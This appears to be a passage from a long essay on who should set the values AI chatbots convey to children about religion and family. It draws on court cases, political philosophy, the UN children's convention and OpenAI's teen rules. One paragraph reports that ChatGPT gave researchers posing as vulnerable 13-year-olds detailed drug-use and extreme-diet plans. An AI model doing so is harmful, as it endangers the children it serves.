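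- Judge Boggs thought the burden was real. He compared the books to those that the Catholic Church had once forbidden its members to read on pain of mortal sin. He voted with the others, reluctantly, because he thought that only the Supreme Court should expand parents' rights so far.

Macedo sides with the school board, but he accepts Boggs's point that the books made it harder for the parents to pass on their faith. Boggs is surely right about this, because a child who spends years reading respectful stories about many religions may well conclude that religion is a matter of choice. The parents also believed that letting their children read the books risked damnation. Macedo answers that citizens share political power and therefore owe each other certain things, including respect for their equal rights. He doubts that schools can teach this without showing children the religious diversity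 of their own country.

In Mahmoud v. Taylor, the storybook case, the Supreme Court came much closer to Boggs's view than to Lively's. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Alito wrote that using the books without notifying parents or letting them opt their children out imposed the kind of burden the Court had rejected in the Amish case, Wisconsin v. Yoder. Religion News Service reports that Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, repeated Lively's argument that exposure to contrary beliefs does not violate anyone's religious freedom. Lively's reasoning is now a poor guide to American law, but it is still a serious argument about what schools should do.

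### A tutor at school and a companion at home

Much of the dispute also applies to an AI tutor that a public school requires. Lively said the case might have been different if the schools had disciplined children for disputing what they read. A tutor that explains Hinduism is like the Hawkins County textbooks, but one that marks down a pupil's essay until the pupil agrees with the tutor is closer to compulsion. Lively and Boggs also agreed that schools may teach civil tolerance, meaning that people of every religion have the same rights, but not that every religion is equally true. A developer could apply that distinction to a tutor with little change.

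Giving parents notice is harder with a tutor than with a storybook, which they can read in advance, because a tutor writes its answers only after the pupil asks. Lapis (2026) observes that the Court in Mahmoud didn't specify when or how schools should notify parents, or whether children who opt out need other lessons. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *FAQ*, the Court suggested that courts may treat requirements for young children differently from those for high-school students, and it described the storybooks as conveying a particular viewpoint. So a school would probably need to tell parents which subjects its tutor will discuss and how it handles disputed ones.

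Opting out, however, could become very easy. Sotomayor feared impossible administrative burdens if schools had to accommodate every religious objection, but with a tutor, a school might only need to change a setting for one child. If every family chose its own version, though, pupils would lose much of what Kennedy and Macedo wanted from the reading classes. Even an unaltered tutor offers little of it, because each child talks to it alone and might hear about a Muslim classmate's beliefs without ever talking to that classmate. Callan told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that empathy is harder when citizens don't know people whose lives are very different from their own, and he called the continued segregation of American schools a shameful failure.

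The civic claim gives the state much less authority over a companion that a child uses at home. Tennessee compelled the Hawkins County families only if they stayed in public schools. They could legally choose a church school or teach at home, although Boggs noted that even modest tuition would roughly double what an average resident paid in state and local taxes. Gutmann also leaves parents room to pass on their own idea of a good life. A government that dictated what a companion says about God to a child at home would take over the parents' share of authority.

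Gutmann's theory also counts against giving the companion's developer sole authority over what it teaches. Gutmann opposes exclusive educational authority for parents, professionals, philosopher-kings or "self-appointed vanguards who shield themselves from public accountability". A company that shapes the moral outlook of millions of teenagers without answering to anybody might fit that last description. The public could reasonably require the company to disclose the rules its companion follows, even if the public doesn't write them.

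### Keeping a culture alive

The law professor Nomi Stolzenberg defended the Hawkins County families on communal grounds. She argued in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* that teaching many viewpoints in a tolerant, objective way threatened the survival of the families' culture. In a passage that Macedo quotes, she called assimilation an "insidious cousin of totalitarianism". According to Gutmann (2010) in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, the philosopher Charles Taylor holds more generally that cultural communities are entitled to survive, with the state's protection, if they respect basic individual rights.

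The argument is strongest for languages. No family can keep a language alive alone, because a child needs other people to speak it with. If an AI tutor explains fractions better in English than in Welsh, a Welsh-speaking boy has a reason to do his homework in English every evening, and he may gradually use Welsh less even though nobody has disparaged it. His parents can insist on Welsh at dinner, but they can't build an AI tutor that teaches as well in Welsh as in English.

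The Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 United Nations treaty, gives the communal claim some support. Article 30 protects the right of a child from an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority, or an Indigenous child, to enjoy the group's culture, practise its religion and use its language together with its other members. Under Article 29(1)(c), education should develop respect for the child's parents, for the child's own cultural identity, language and values, for the national values of the country where the child lives and of any country the child comes from, and for other civilisations. This clause includes both the civic and the communal claims and doesn't rank them.

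The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds governments, not chatbot developers, and the United States has never ratified it. The right in Article 30 belongs to the child rather than to the community's leaders, so although a community can cite it against a government that bans its language, it would be odd to use it to stop a child from leaving the community.

Gutmann rejects survival rights for cultures because she thinks a democracy owes equal respect to individuals, not groups. But she thinks linguistic minorities that are too poor to maintain their language on equal terms may claim special resources. Indigenous groups that govern themselves democratically also have a strong claim to educate their children in their own culture, as long as they teach them to be equal citizens. On these grounds, a government might well pay for a tutor in a minority language, but it would have much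 less reason to pay for one that tells children every other religion is false.

### Systems built for a community

Existing systems differ widely in who sets their content. Text with Jesus is a company's product that lets users pick a denomination, so a Methodist child can get an answer labelled Methodist that no Methodist body has approved. Magisterium AI, made by the company Longbeard, answers questions from a library of Catholic documents and cites them. Longbeard chooses and arranges the documents, but Church authorities wrote many of them, and readers can check an answer against its source.

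Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further towards community control. It collected recordings from Māori speakers, used them to build speech recognition for the language, and kept control of the data. This is a language tool, not a moral adviser for children, but it shows that a fairly small community can own part of the technology.

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these systems changes what children believe or which language they speak, so for now the case for them rests on argument. A useful evaluation would also ask community members, including those who disagree with the community's leaders, whether they recognise their tradition in the systems' answers.

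### Majorities, leaders and mixed families

Critics of the civic claim fear that majorities will use it to impose their own way of life, as Oregon's majority did with its compulsory public-school law in the 1920s. Gutmann shares this fear, and accuses philosophers who want society united around one common good of wanting us "to live in Salem, but not believe in witches". She replies that the principle of non-repression binds majorities too, and she relies on professional educators to enforce it. Sherry reports that Gutmann thinks teachers are badly placed to do this because they have low pay, low status and little control over their classrooms. They would have even less control over a tutor that answers each pupil privately.

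Courts may not help either. Boggs warned in 1987 that, as he understood the law, a school board could assign books that gave an overwhelmingly negative view of Jews, as long as the books didn't present anything as religious truth. Majorities can also impose their habits without noticing. Gutmann describes a French school that expelled three Muslim girls for wearing headscarves, although French schools allowed crucifixes and yarmulkes because they were "inconspicuous". A tutor built for the majority could make the same mistake by treating a familiar religion as ordinary and an unfamiliar one as a sensitive topic.

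None of this supports letting a government that doesn't answer to voters decide what AI teaches children. Gutmann's argument depends on citizens being able to change what their schools teach, so it can't justify a toy that repeats a one-party state's positions to a four-year-old, and China's new rules on human-like AI would need some other defence.

The claim that communities should decide has a similar problem, because members of a community disagree. If a 14-year-old asks a Muslim community's assistant whether a woman may lead prayers, someone has to choose which Muslims' answer she gets, and those with the authority to choose may be the people she disagrees with. Defenders can fairly reply that every school and congregation has leaders, and that outsiders are worse judges of a tradition than its members. But an assistant that gives only the leaders' answer presents their view as the whole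 tradition's. Gutmann would judge a community partly by how it treats its own dissenters. By that standard, the assistant should tell the girl what most authorities hold and that some Muslims disagree.

Many children also belong to more than one community. A boy in Montreal might have a Haitian Catholic mother, an Algerian Muslim father and a French-speaking school. Gutmann thinks this is normal, since people draw on many cultures and reinterpret them. Someone who thinks communities should decide can answer that the boy may use both a Catholic assistant and a Muslim one, and that neither community needs to be the only voice he hears. This concession seems right, but it greatly weakens the argument from survival, because a community that is content to be one voice among several can't also demand protection from the others.

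### What each would tell the child

A child types: "My parents make me go to services. Do I have to believe it?"

A school tutor built on the civic claim might say, "The government can't tell you what to believe, and neither can your school. Your parents can usually decide whether you go to services while you're young. People in your class believe different things, and all of them have the same rights." It would explain what the religion teaches if the child asked, but wouldn't say whether the religion is true. Callan would probably add that thoughtful people disagree about this, which some devout parents would resent. People who hold the civic claim have much less to say about a companion at home, and would mostly want it not to mock the family's religion or stop the child from thinking about other views.

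An assistant built for a community would answer from that community's perspective, so answers would vary between communities. An evangelical assistant might say that faith matters more than attendance and offer to talk through the child's doubts. A Jewish one might say that many people in synagogue have the same doubts and belong there anyway. Either might suggest talking to a minister or a rabbi. These answers would stay the same even if this child's father wanted something stricter, unlike those of a chatbot that follows parents' instructions.

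## The view that developers should set common values

A chatbot can follow a parent's wishes only after the parent opens a settings page, and voters are responsible for a tutor only once their school board buys it. Children start using chatbots without waiting for either. If a ten-year-old asks a general assistant whether God is angry with her, the reply will reflect whatever values its developer gave it. Some people conclude that developers should choose these values openly, apply them to every child, and take the blame when they choose badly.

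### Why a developer has to choose

A system has to behave somehow even when parents give it no instructions. Refusing to discuss God would not avoid the problem, since the girl would learn something from the refusal too. A more intelligent model would not avoid it either. OpenAI, which publishes a document called the Model Spec setting out how its models should behave, argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, so people have to make them and should write them down where others can object.

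Many children also have no parent who will step in. OpenAI's parental controls work only if both parent and teenager opt in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, said it wanted the chatbot to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". Some of the unhappy children who confide first in a chatbot probably have parents who pay little attention, and a system that waited for parents' instructions would fail them.

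A developer can also consult psychologists, which few families can do. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules for teenagers. Research may be able to show whether a 13-year-old is likely to take a chatbot's "I missed you" literally, but it can't show how far she ought to defer to her grandmother.

One company is also easier to hold responsible than a million parents. Published rules help outsiders tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or a policy. *SpecEval* (2025) tests a company's model against the company's published rules, using a model from the same company as the judge. This mainly measures consistency, because the judge may share the tested model's blind spots.

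Some check of this kind is necessary because a company's models don't always do what it intends. In 2025 a watchdog group had researchers pose as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ABC News reports that ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use or extreme diets.

These arguments show that a developer has to set a starting point and should be accountable for it, but not that the developer should settle every question or prevent families and schools from changing its choices.

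### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to the Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers "like teens", and be open about what they can expect. It also lists subjects on which the model should take extra care.

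Some of these rules protect teenagers from injuries that almost any parent would want to prevent, but others depend on a view of how teenagers should live.

| Rule | What it guards against | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care over self-harm, disordered eating, drugs and dangerous activities | Injury or death | How much plain information a teenager needs to stay safe |
| Extra care over sexual or romantic role play and explicit content | Sexualised conversation with a minor | Whether a 17-year-old's love story counts |
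| Extra care over requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour | A teenager hiding an addiction or an eating disorder | What counts as unsafe |
| Encouraging offline relationships and trusted adults | Isolation | Which adults deserve trust |
| Treating teenagers "like teens" | Adult material on one side, condescension on the other | How much independence a teenager should have |
| No romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence, or hints of feeling or consciousness (August 2026) | Attachment that rests on a false belief about the chatbot | Whether its company is bad for a child who has no other |

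A safety rule about secrets can easily become a rule about family life. The December version concerned unsafe behaviour. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), OpenAI proposed a broader minimum standard, under which AI systems would not encourage teenagers to isolate themselves or keep secrets, dangerous or not, from trusted adults. If a 15-year-old in a strict household asks whether to tell his father that he is gay, the safest advice might be to wait until he has somewhere else to live. The December version would allow that advice, but the broader standard would not, because the advice encourages a secret.

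O'Leary explained the principle "Treat teens like teens" as neither talking down to teenagers nor exposing them to things they shouldn't see. But a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old need different treatment, and families disagree about what either should be free to do. In its comment on the principles, the psychological association asked developers to be more protective with younger users.

OpenAI includes its Under-18 Principles among the rules that neither users nor businesses building on its models can override. Its preference for steering teenagers towards trusted adults is therefore as fixed as its limits on self-harm, though the case for fixing it is much weaker.

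The August 2026 revision went furthest into contested questions. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model shouldn't call itself a friend, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. OpenAI had already moved in this direction for adults. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) records a section, added in October 2025, that instructs models to support users' real-world relationships and discourage dependence on the assistant.

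Other developers have tried something similar. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes an instruction that Claude should not let users become emotionally attached to it, and objects that this could be especially bad for people with no other relationships. OpenAI's answer is to direct such people towards others. This is good advice for most teenagers, but it doesn't much help a 14-year-old who has already tried turning to other people.

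### What ChatGPT for Teens teaches about work

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot that OpenAI automatically gives to anyone it believes is under 18. It includes Study Mode, in which the chatbot asks guiding questions and works through a problem in steps. OpenAI did not make Study Mode the default. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a "responsible homework reminder" redirects teenagers to Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment.

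This teaching method also carries a moral lesson, that understanding the work matters more than finishing it. Most teachers would agree, but a girl who has one worksheet left after an evening working in her parents' restaurant may not, and her parents might agree with her. The chatbot also has to guess why she wants the answer. Her teacher may have allowed the class to use AI for this assignment, or she may already understand the algebra and want to check her work.

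OpenAI defends the design with research on learning. Allison Mishkin, its head of child development, said that people learn more effectively when they "actively engage and struggle with concepts", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Jonas told Engadget that several randomised trials of Study Mode had shown gains in performance, but she declined to give figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the gains are. Even good figures would only show that pupils learn more, and wouldn't settle whether teenagers should value effort for its own sake. OpenAI agrees on that question with Robert Maginnis, the critic of "moral deskilling".

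The reminder applies to schoolwork. A boy who asks whether to report a friend for stealing can presumably still get a finished answer, although Maginnis would think he needs to struggle with that question more than with algebra.

### Developers that draw the line elsewhere

Anthropic, which makes Claude, requires users of its own app to be at least 18. An adults-only rule spares a company from deciding how to treat a 13-year-old only if it keeps children out, and minimum ages haven't kept younger children off other chatbots. Anthropic also lets other organisations build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, so its values still reach children, who may not know they are talking to Claude inside a tutoring app.

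Anthropic has also relied less than OpenAI on detailed rules. Its constitution gives Claude principles to weigh against each other. The Future of Life Institute complained in November 2025 that this left the intended behaviour unspecified when those principles conflict. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, after that criticism. Parents can predict an answer more easily under OpenAI's approach, though Anthropic's may work better for questions nobody foresaw.

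In 2025 Google, unlike Anthropic, began letting children under 13 use Gemini, through accounts that parents manage with its Family Link service. It warned parents that its filters were imperfect and suggested they explain to their children that Gemini isn't a person. This approach relies on attentive parents, but people who argue for common values assume that many children don't have one.

Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, thinks AI companions are unsafe for children altogether, so he does not want companies to write better rules for them. Jonas replies that teenagers will use AI anyway and that the alternative is a less safe product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Her argument depends partly on identifying teenagers, and OpenAI hasn't said how accurately its system does that. The company says it will apply the teenage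 rules when it is unsure of a user's age.

Developers hardly share common values yet, since one company admits adults, another teenagers and a third small children. OpenAI has tried to spread some of its own values with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which released free policies that other companies can adapt, on subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, called them "a meaningful safety floor". None of them is about religion, politics or obedience, which probably made them easier to agree on.

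### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

Developers could compromise between this view and the previous two by setting a few fixed limits for every child and, for everything else, defaults that families or schools could change. OpenAI proposed a version of this to European regulators, starting with strong protections and then adding parents' choices.

The *Model Spec* (2025) already has this structure. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines that context alone can override come last, so a user who asks for a pirate's voice doesn't also have to ask for swearing. Parents have no rank of their own in this order. A daughter, as the user, can explicitly ask for a one-sided case against her father's religion and may well get it.

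The compromise depends on which rules are fixed. One reasonable test is whether breaking a rule could cause a child serious harm that people with very different religions and politics would recognise. This test gives clearer answers on some subjects than on others.

How much a chatbot encourages children to obey their parents should mostly be a default that families can change. The chatbot might accept that parents can set bedtimes and chores, and help a boy who wants to give up the violin to put his case politely. A family that expects more deference could ask for it. But no setting may allow the chatbot to tell a child to put up with being beaten or to keep her from learning how to get help.

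Much the same division applies to religion. By default, the chatbot would explain what each religion teaches without judging whether it is true. A Catholic family could have it start from Catholic teaching, but nobody should be able to make it lie about what Muslims believe. OpenAI's existing commitments are in line with this, since it has promised that customisation in ChatGPT won't override anything above the level of guidelines, and it ranks truthfulness and objectivity above that level.

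Nearly everyone would support a fixed ban on sexual role play with children. The chatbot would provide facts about puberty and consent by default, and parents could reasonably ask for less detail for a nine-year-old. People disagree about moral judgements. If a boy who thinks he is gay asks what his church teaches, the chatbot could tell him that the church considers gay sex a sin. The test would probably rule out telling him that he is damned, because that might harm a frightened 14-year-old. Some parents believe that damnation is the more serious harm, so they would regard this limit as a doctrine about religion, whatever the developer calls it.

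Politics seems easier, at least in a democracy. OpenAI has fixed commitments against using its models to manipulate people or erode civic participation, and it treats neutrality on political questions as a default. A father who wants his daughter to become a socialist loses little if the chatbot keeps giving her both sides, because he can argue with her at dinner.

### Mandate and money

Nobody elected OpenAI to shape children's values, and the company seems uneasy about the role. It has written that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its Under-18 Principles do this to a small extent. Dozens of its employees have written parts of the Model Spec. OpenAI has also gathered views from about 1,000 people, but acknowledged that they didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.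 The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out that under an earlier version of the Model Spec, whoever controlled the top level could change the other rules.

Defenders can answer that the mandate a company needs depends on how much it decides. It hardly needs a vote to stop its product from helping a 13-year-old starve herself, but it needs more support to decide whom a teenager should confide in. Publishing a rule doesn't mean anyone has consented to it. Families can switch chatbots, though most children use one of a few popular ones. The lack of a mandate is therefore a good reason for companies to set few fixed rules.

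The other worry is that companies have a financial incentive to make chatbots friendly. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that friendliness increases engagement and revenue for chatbots, as it does for social media. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a more muted tone, users complained so much that it partly restored the previous model within a day. A company that depends on subscribers will find it hard to keep its chatbot reserved with teenagers who want warmth.

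OpenAI says it trains its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people on the site when that doesn't benefit them. Its rule against calling the chatbot a friend appears likely to reduce engagement. Other choices fit its interests better. The Korea Times notes that homework help could bring its products into more schools, and one of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Sending a child to a trusted adult whenever a question gets difficult may help the child, and it also protects OpenAI.

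A company can profit from a good rule, so none of this makes the rules wrong. It does mean that people outside the company should check whether the company follows them. OpenAI now publishes results of tests on teenage safety, which cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The results do not cover encouraging emotional dependence, which is the subject of its newest rule.

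### Whether a default can be neutral

Some critics think that developers who claim to set neutral defaults are passing off their own outlook as neutral. One of OpenAI's examples gives them some support. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI approves of a reply that supplies the plan and disapproves of one that first asks the user to consider the ethics. Leaving out the ethics may be ordinary politeness toward an adult. But if a 14-year-old asked for the same plan for a class project and got that reply, her parents might object that it taught her to see selling cigarettes as an ordinary business.

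Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. The Hawkins County reading books may have been neutral in aim but not in effect. A chatbot that describes ten religions in the same friendly tone will likewise make it harder for some families to pass on their faith. No default can be neutral in effect, because families start with different beliefs.

A developer can still aim to be fair. It can ask whether Baptists and atheists would each recognise the chatbot's account of their beliefs, and researchers can measure whether its answers lean one way. But this aim assumes that people with different beliefs deserve an equal hearing, a liberal idea that the Hawkins County parents rejected for their own children. OpenAI admits that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden". That is more honest than calling its defaults neutral, and it means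 the company has to argue for them.

### The default reply

When a child types, "My parents make me go to services. Do I have to believe it?", a developer who held this view would want a reply that could go to any child, such as "Going to services and believing are different. Your parents can usually decide whether you go while you're young. Nobody can make you believe something by ordering you to, though religions disagree about whether you should try to believe. Which part do you find hard?"

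Under OpenAI's principles, the chatbot would probably also suggest talking to a parent or another trusted adult. If the child seemed afraid of being punished for having doubts, the chatbot would help the child find someone safe to tell, and no setting could switch that off.

A Muslim family could have the reply begin with what Islam teaches about belief, and a humanist family could have it begin with reasons for doubt. Some parents would dislike the reply's first sentence because they think children come to believe by going to worship. They could ask the chatbot to explain that idea first.

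## The view that the child's growing capacity should decide

A reply written for any child has to suit both a six-year-old and a 16-year-old. The 16-year-old may leave home in two years and has probably argued with his parents about religion, while the six-year-old may only want to know whether she is in trouble. People who hold the fourth view think authority should depend on this difference. Adults should direct a small child, then give up authority one subject at a time as the child becomes able to judge for herself.

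Defenders of this view think adults hold authority over a child's convictions only on the child's behalf and only for a time. They don't want children to decide everything, and they accept that parents, schools and companies all have a role.

### The articles of the treaty

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives this view a legal form. Under article 5, governments must respect the right and duty of parents to give a child "appropriate direction and guidance" consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". The extended family or community may share this role where local custom provides for it. The guidance concerns rights that the child already has. Under the treaty, a father who teaches his son to pray is helping the son exercise the son's religious freedom, whereas Charles Fried would have said that the father was exercising his own.

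Six other articles bear on what a chatbot may tell a child and whom it may tell about the child.

| Article | What the child has | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A right to express views on everything that affects the child | Adults weigh the views by the child's age and maturity |
| 13 | Freedom to seek, receive and pass on ideas of all kinds | Laws needed to protect other people, national security, public order, health or morals |
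| 14 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Parents may direct how the child uses it, in line with evolving capacities |
| 16 | Protection from arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence | Interference that is lawful and not arbitrary |
| 17 | Access to material from many national and international sources | Guidelines against material that would injure the child |
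| 18 | Parents whose basic concern is the child's best interests | Parents keep the primary responsibility for upbringing |

None of these articles sets an age at which control passes to the child. An early draft of Article 14 expressly included the freedom to adopt a religion of one's choice, but negotiators dropped those words after objections, mainly from Muslim-majority countries. Several governments then ratified the treaty with reservations to the article. A lawyer could therefore argue that the article protects a child's conscience within a religion more clearly than it protects a decision to leave one.

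*The Principle of Evolving Capacities* (Varadan, 2019) points out that the phrase "evolving capacities" appears only twice in the treaty, both times to describe how parents should guide a child. It appears more than 80 times in the general comments, in which the treaty's supervisory committee explains how to apply the treaty. These comments carry authority but don't bind governments as the treaty does, so much of the fourth view's legal support comes from interpretations of the treaty rather than its text.

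### What "evolving capacities" means

The most influential interpreter of the phrase "evolving capacities" is Gerison Lansdown, who founded the Children's Rights Alliance for England. In *The Evolving Capacities of the Child*, a study for UNICEF, Lansdown (2005) finds three ideas in the phrase. The developmental idea is that governments must provide the conditions in which abilities grow, such as schooling and play. The emancipatory idea is that adults must hand over decisions as a child becomes competent to make them. The protective idea is that because children are still developing, they have a right to be kept out of activities likely to harm them.

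A product can easily satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, an app that forwards every question to a parent may protect a child well but give her no practice in making decisions.

Lansdown also separates four levels of involvement in a decision: receiving information, expressing an informed view, having that view taken into account, and being the main or joint decision-maker. Article 12 entitles any child who can form a view to the first three levels, at which adults still decide. The fourth comes from article 5, which Lansdown reads as implying a transfer of responsibility. She stresses that having rights never depends on ability, which affects only who exercises them. A baby, for example, has freedom of religion.

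Lansdown adds that nobody should force a child to make a decision she doesn't feel ready for. This warning is useful to developers because a chatbot that answers every religious doubt with "only you can decide that" may sound respectful to a teenager, but could leave an anxious nine-year-old feeling that she has to decide right away whether God exists.

Lansdown suggests a sliding scale for judging when a child is ready to decide. The more serious the decision, the more understanding the child needs. When little is at risk, the child doesn't have to prove much, and an adult who wants to overrule her should have to show both that she doesn't understand the choice and that it would be bad for her.

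### What the UN has added

*General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the idea to computers and phones. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which supervises the treaty, wrote it after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The Committee thinks evolving capacities matter especially online, because children can act there with less supervision. It wants parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to change as the child grows, and warns that tracking tools can stop a child from reaching a helpline. It says children should be able to use online counselling without a parent's consent, and schools shouldn't use technology to record what a child does and pass it to parents without the child's knowledge or consent. It also says filters should block only harmful material.

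The comment covers artificial intelligence but predates ChatGPT, and one passage fits chatbots badly. The Committee asks governments to ensure that automated systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Read literally, this would forbid an AI maths tutor from cheering up a discouraged pupil. The Committee was presumably thinking of advertising and recommendation feeds, since the same paragraph objects to systems that infer a child's feelings. But any conversation influences a child, so developers need to know which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and the Committee doesn't tell them.

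The Committee on the Rights of the Child returned to article 5 in 2023 because it thought governments were misreading the article. According to a paper published by the Council of Europe, some states feared that children's rights would undermine parents, and the Committee saw this fear turning into a "normative pushback". The Committee's *Statement on article 5* replied that parents' authority is real but not absolute, and that evolving capacities help protect a child from "arbitrary family control". As a child learns more, parents should gradually, and at no fixed point, turn direction into reminders and advice, and later into "an exchange on an equal footing".

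Many parents could accept all of that, but they will have more trouble with the Committee's claim that states need not respect parental guidance that "would promote discrimination". Its examples include child marriage and female genital mutilation, which are easy cases. But many families teach their daughters that only men may be priests, and the Committee's wording could cover that teaching too.

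UNICEF has adapted the advice to AI without making it much more specific. *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025), now in its third edition, asks governments and companies to support children's best interests and development, include children, and be accountable to them. A developer could agree with all of this and still not know whether to let a father read his daughter's questions about God. *Growing with Rights* (2026), an update of Lansdown's study, is more helpful on the dilemma. It warns that overprotection can silence children while underprotection exposes them to harm, and it lists manipulation and loss of privacy among the risks of new AI tools. A later policy brief, *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), calls for regulation to prevent harm from chatbots and companions, with roles for businesses, parents and communities as well as governments.

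### A doctor, a girl and her mother

English courts faced a similar question about medicine in the 1980s. The health department had advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a Catholic mother of ten, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. She lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985).

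Lord Scarman, in the majority, held that a child can consent once she has "sufficient understanding and intelligence to understand fully what is proposed" (quoted in LawTeacher's *Gillick v West Norfolk*). The law recognised no absolute parental authority up to a fixed age. CASCAIDr's *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (2017) summarises the reasoning as follows: parents have rights only as long as the child needs them for protection, and those rights give way as the child becomes able to make up her own mind.

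Even Lord Templeman, who dissented, judged capacity by the matter at hand. He accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to the removal of tonsils or a troublesome appendix, but thought contraception was different because it called for emotional understanding as well as a grasp of the facts. He and Scarman disagreed about how much a girl must understand before she can decide about sex, but they agreed that no single age limit should apply to every treatment.

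Age still matters. MDU's *Gillick competence*, guidance from an organisation that defends British doctors, explains that doctors may presume capacity to consent from 16 and must assess it below that age. Courts have also overruled competent teenagers who refused treatment they needed to survive, so teenagers gained the right to accept treatment earlier than the right to refuse it.

Lord Fraser's part of the ruling may be the most useful for chatbots. Before prescribing, a doctor had to try to persuade the girl to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them. If she refused, he could still treat her, provided that she understood his advice, would probably have sex anyway and was likely to suffer without treatment, and that treatment was in her best interests. A chatbot could likewise encourage a child to discuss a question with their parents without making that a condition of answering.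 The comparison is limited, though, because Fraser's doctor could see the girl, ask her questions and lose his licence if he behaved badly.

### The adult the child will become

Gillick concerns what a child can decide now, while the American philosopher Joel Feinberg was more concerned with what she will be able to decide later. His paper "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) describes "rights-in-trust", which a child can't yet exercise but which adults can violate in advance. An infant can't yet walk down the street, but someone who destroys the use of her legs has already taken away her freedom to do so. Feinberg treats religious freedom the same way. A small child can't choose a faith, and her parents may raise her in theirs, but not in a way that prevents her from ever seriously choosing another.

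Feinberg saw a difficulty in his own account. Parents are supposed to protect the choices of a future adult, but the way they raise her will partly determine that adult's tastes and convictions. If they raise her to be devout, she will probably be glad they did. He answered that even a toddler has a temperament, and that parents who follow her inclinations let her take a growing part in shaping who she becomes.

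A chatbot with memory complicates this answer. Suppose a nine-year-old girl tells it that she finds prayer boring, and it adjusts its answers to suit her for the next seven years. This would appear to follow her inclinations, as Feinberg wanted, but it might also turn a passing mood into a settled trait, and she would have no way of telling. A system designed to protect a child's open future should therefore probably delete much of what young children tell it about their beliefs.

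Justice William Douglas had made a related point in Wisconsin v. Yoder, the 1972 Amish schooling case. He sided with the parents only about Frieda Yoder, who had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school. Nobody had asked the other two teenagers for their views. Douglas thought the decision endangered "the future of the student, not the future of the parents", and that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might be permanently prevented from becoming one. The majority answered that the children's wishes were not before the Court because Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents.

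Douglas required less than Feinberg did. He would have let a 14-year-old close off her own future by choosing the Amish life, as long as the choice was hers. Feinberg would want to know whether she had learned enough about other lives to choose at all. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about a teenager who has talked every night to an assistant that covers only one tradition and who sincerely says she wants no other.

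### Clayton's case against enrolment

In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton, a political philosopher at the University of Warwick, makes the more radical claim that parents should avoid acting on contested religious or philosophical doctrines when they exercise authority over a child. He extends John Rawls's explanation of why governments shouldn't impose a religion. People don't choose their state, can't easily leave it, and live under its coercive power from birth, so it should act on reasons that citizens of different faiths could accept. Clayton observes that a child's relationship to her parents has the same three features. On his view, parents may teach her to be fair and honest but may not enrol her in a religion, for example by baptising her.

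Clayton thinks parents wrong a child by enrolling her in a religion, in the same way that a government would wrong an adult by signing him up to a church, even if he could resign the next day. His objection doesn't depend on enrolment closing the child's future, since a girl baptised at three weeks may still grow up to be an atheist.

One objection is that an infant has no convictions for anyone to override. Clayton replies that the child will have them later, and may then resent having served purposes she rejects. That seems fair, but a woman who finds her faith at 30 may also regret that her scrupulous parents denied her a childhood in it. Parents are also not much like a government, and Brighouse and Swift's point about openness in family life counts against Clayton too.

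These objections to Clayton are much weaker when a company, rather than a parent, is shaping the child's values. A developer has no family life to protect, and its power over millions of children seems more like a state's than a parent's. Someone who thinks Clayton is wrong about baptism could therefore still accept his principle for chatbots, and hold that a general assistant may explain a religion to a child but shouldn't recruit her to it. It is harder to say whether the assistant may recruit her if a parent tells it to. Clayton would say no, because he thinks parents have no such authority to delegate.

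### Mills's objection

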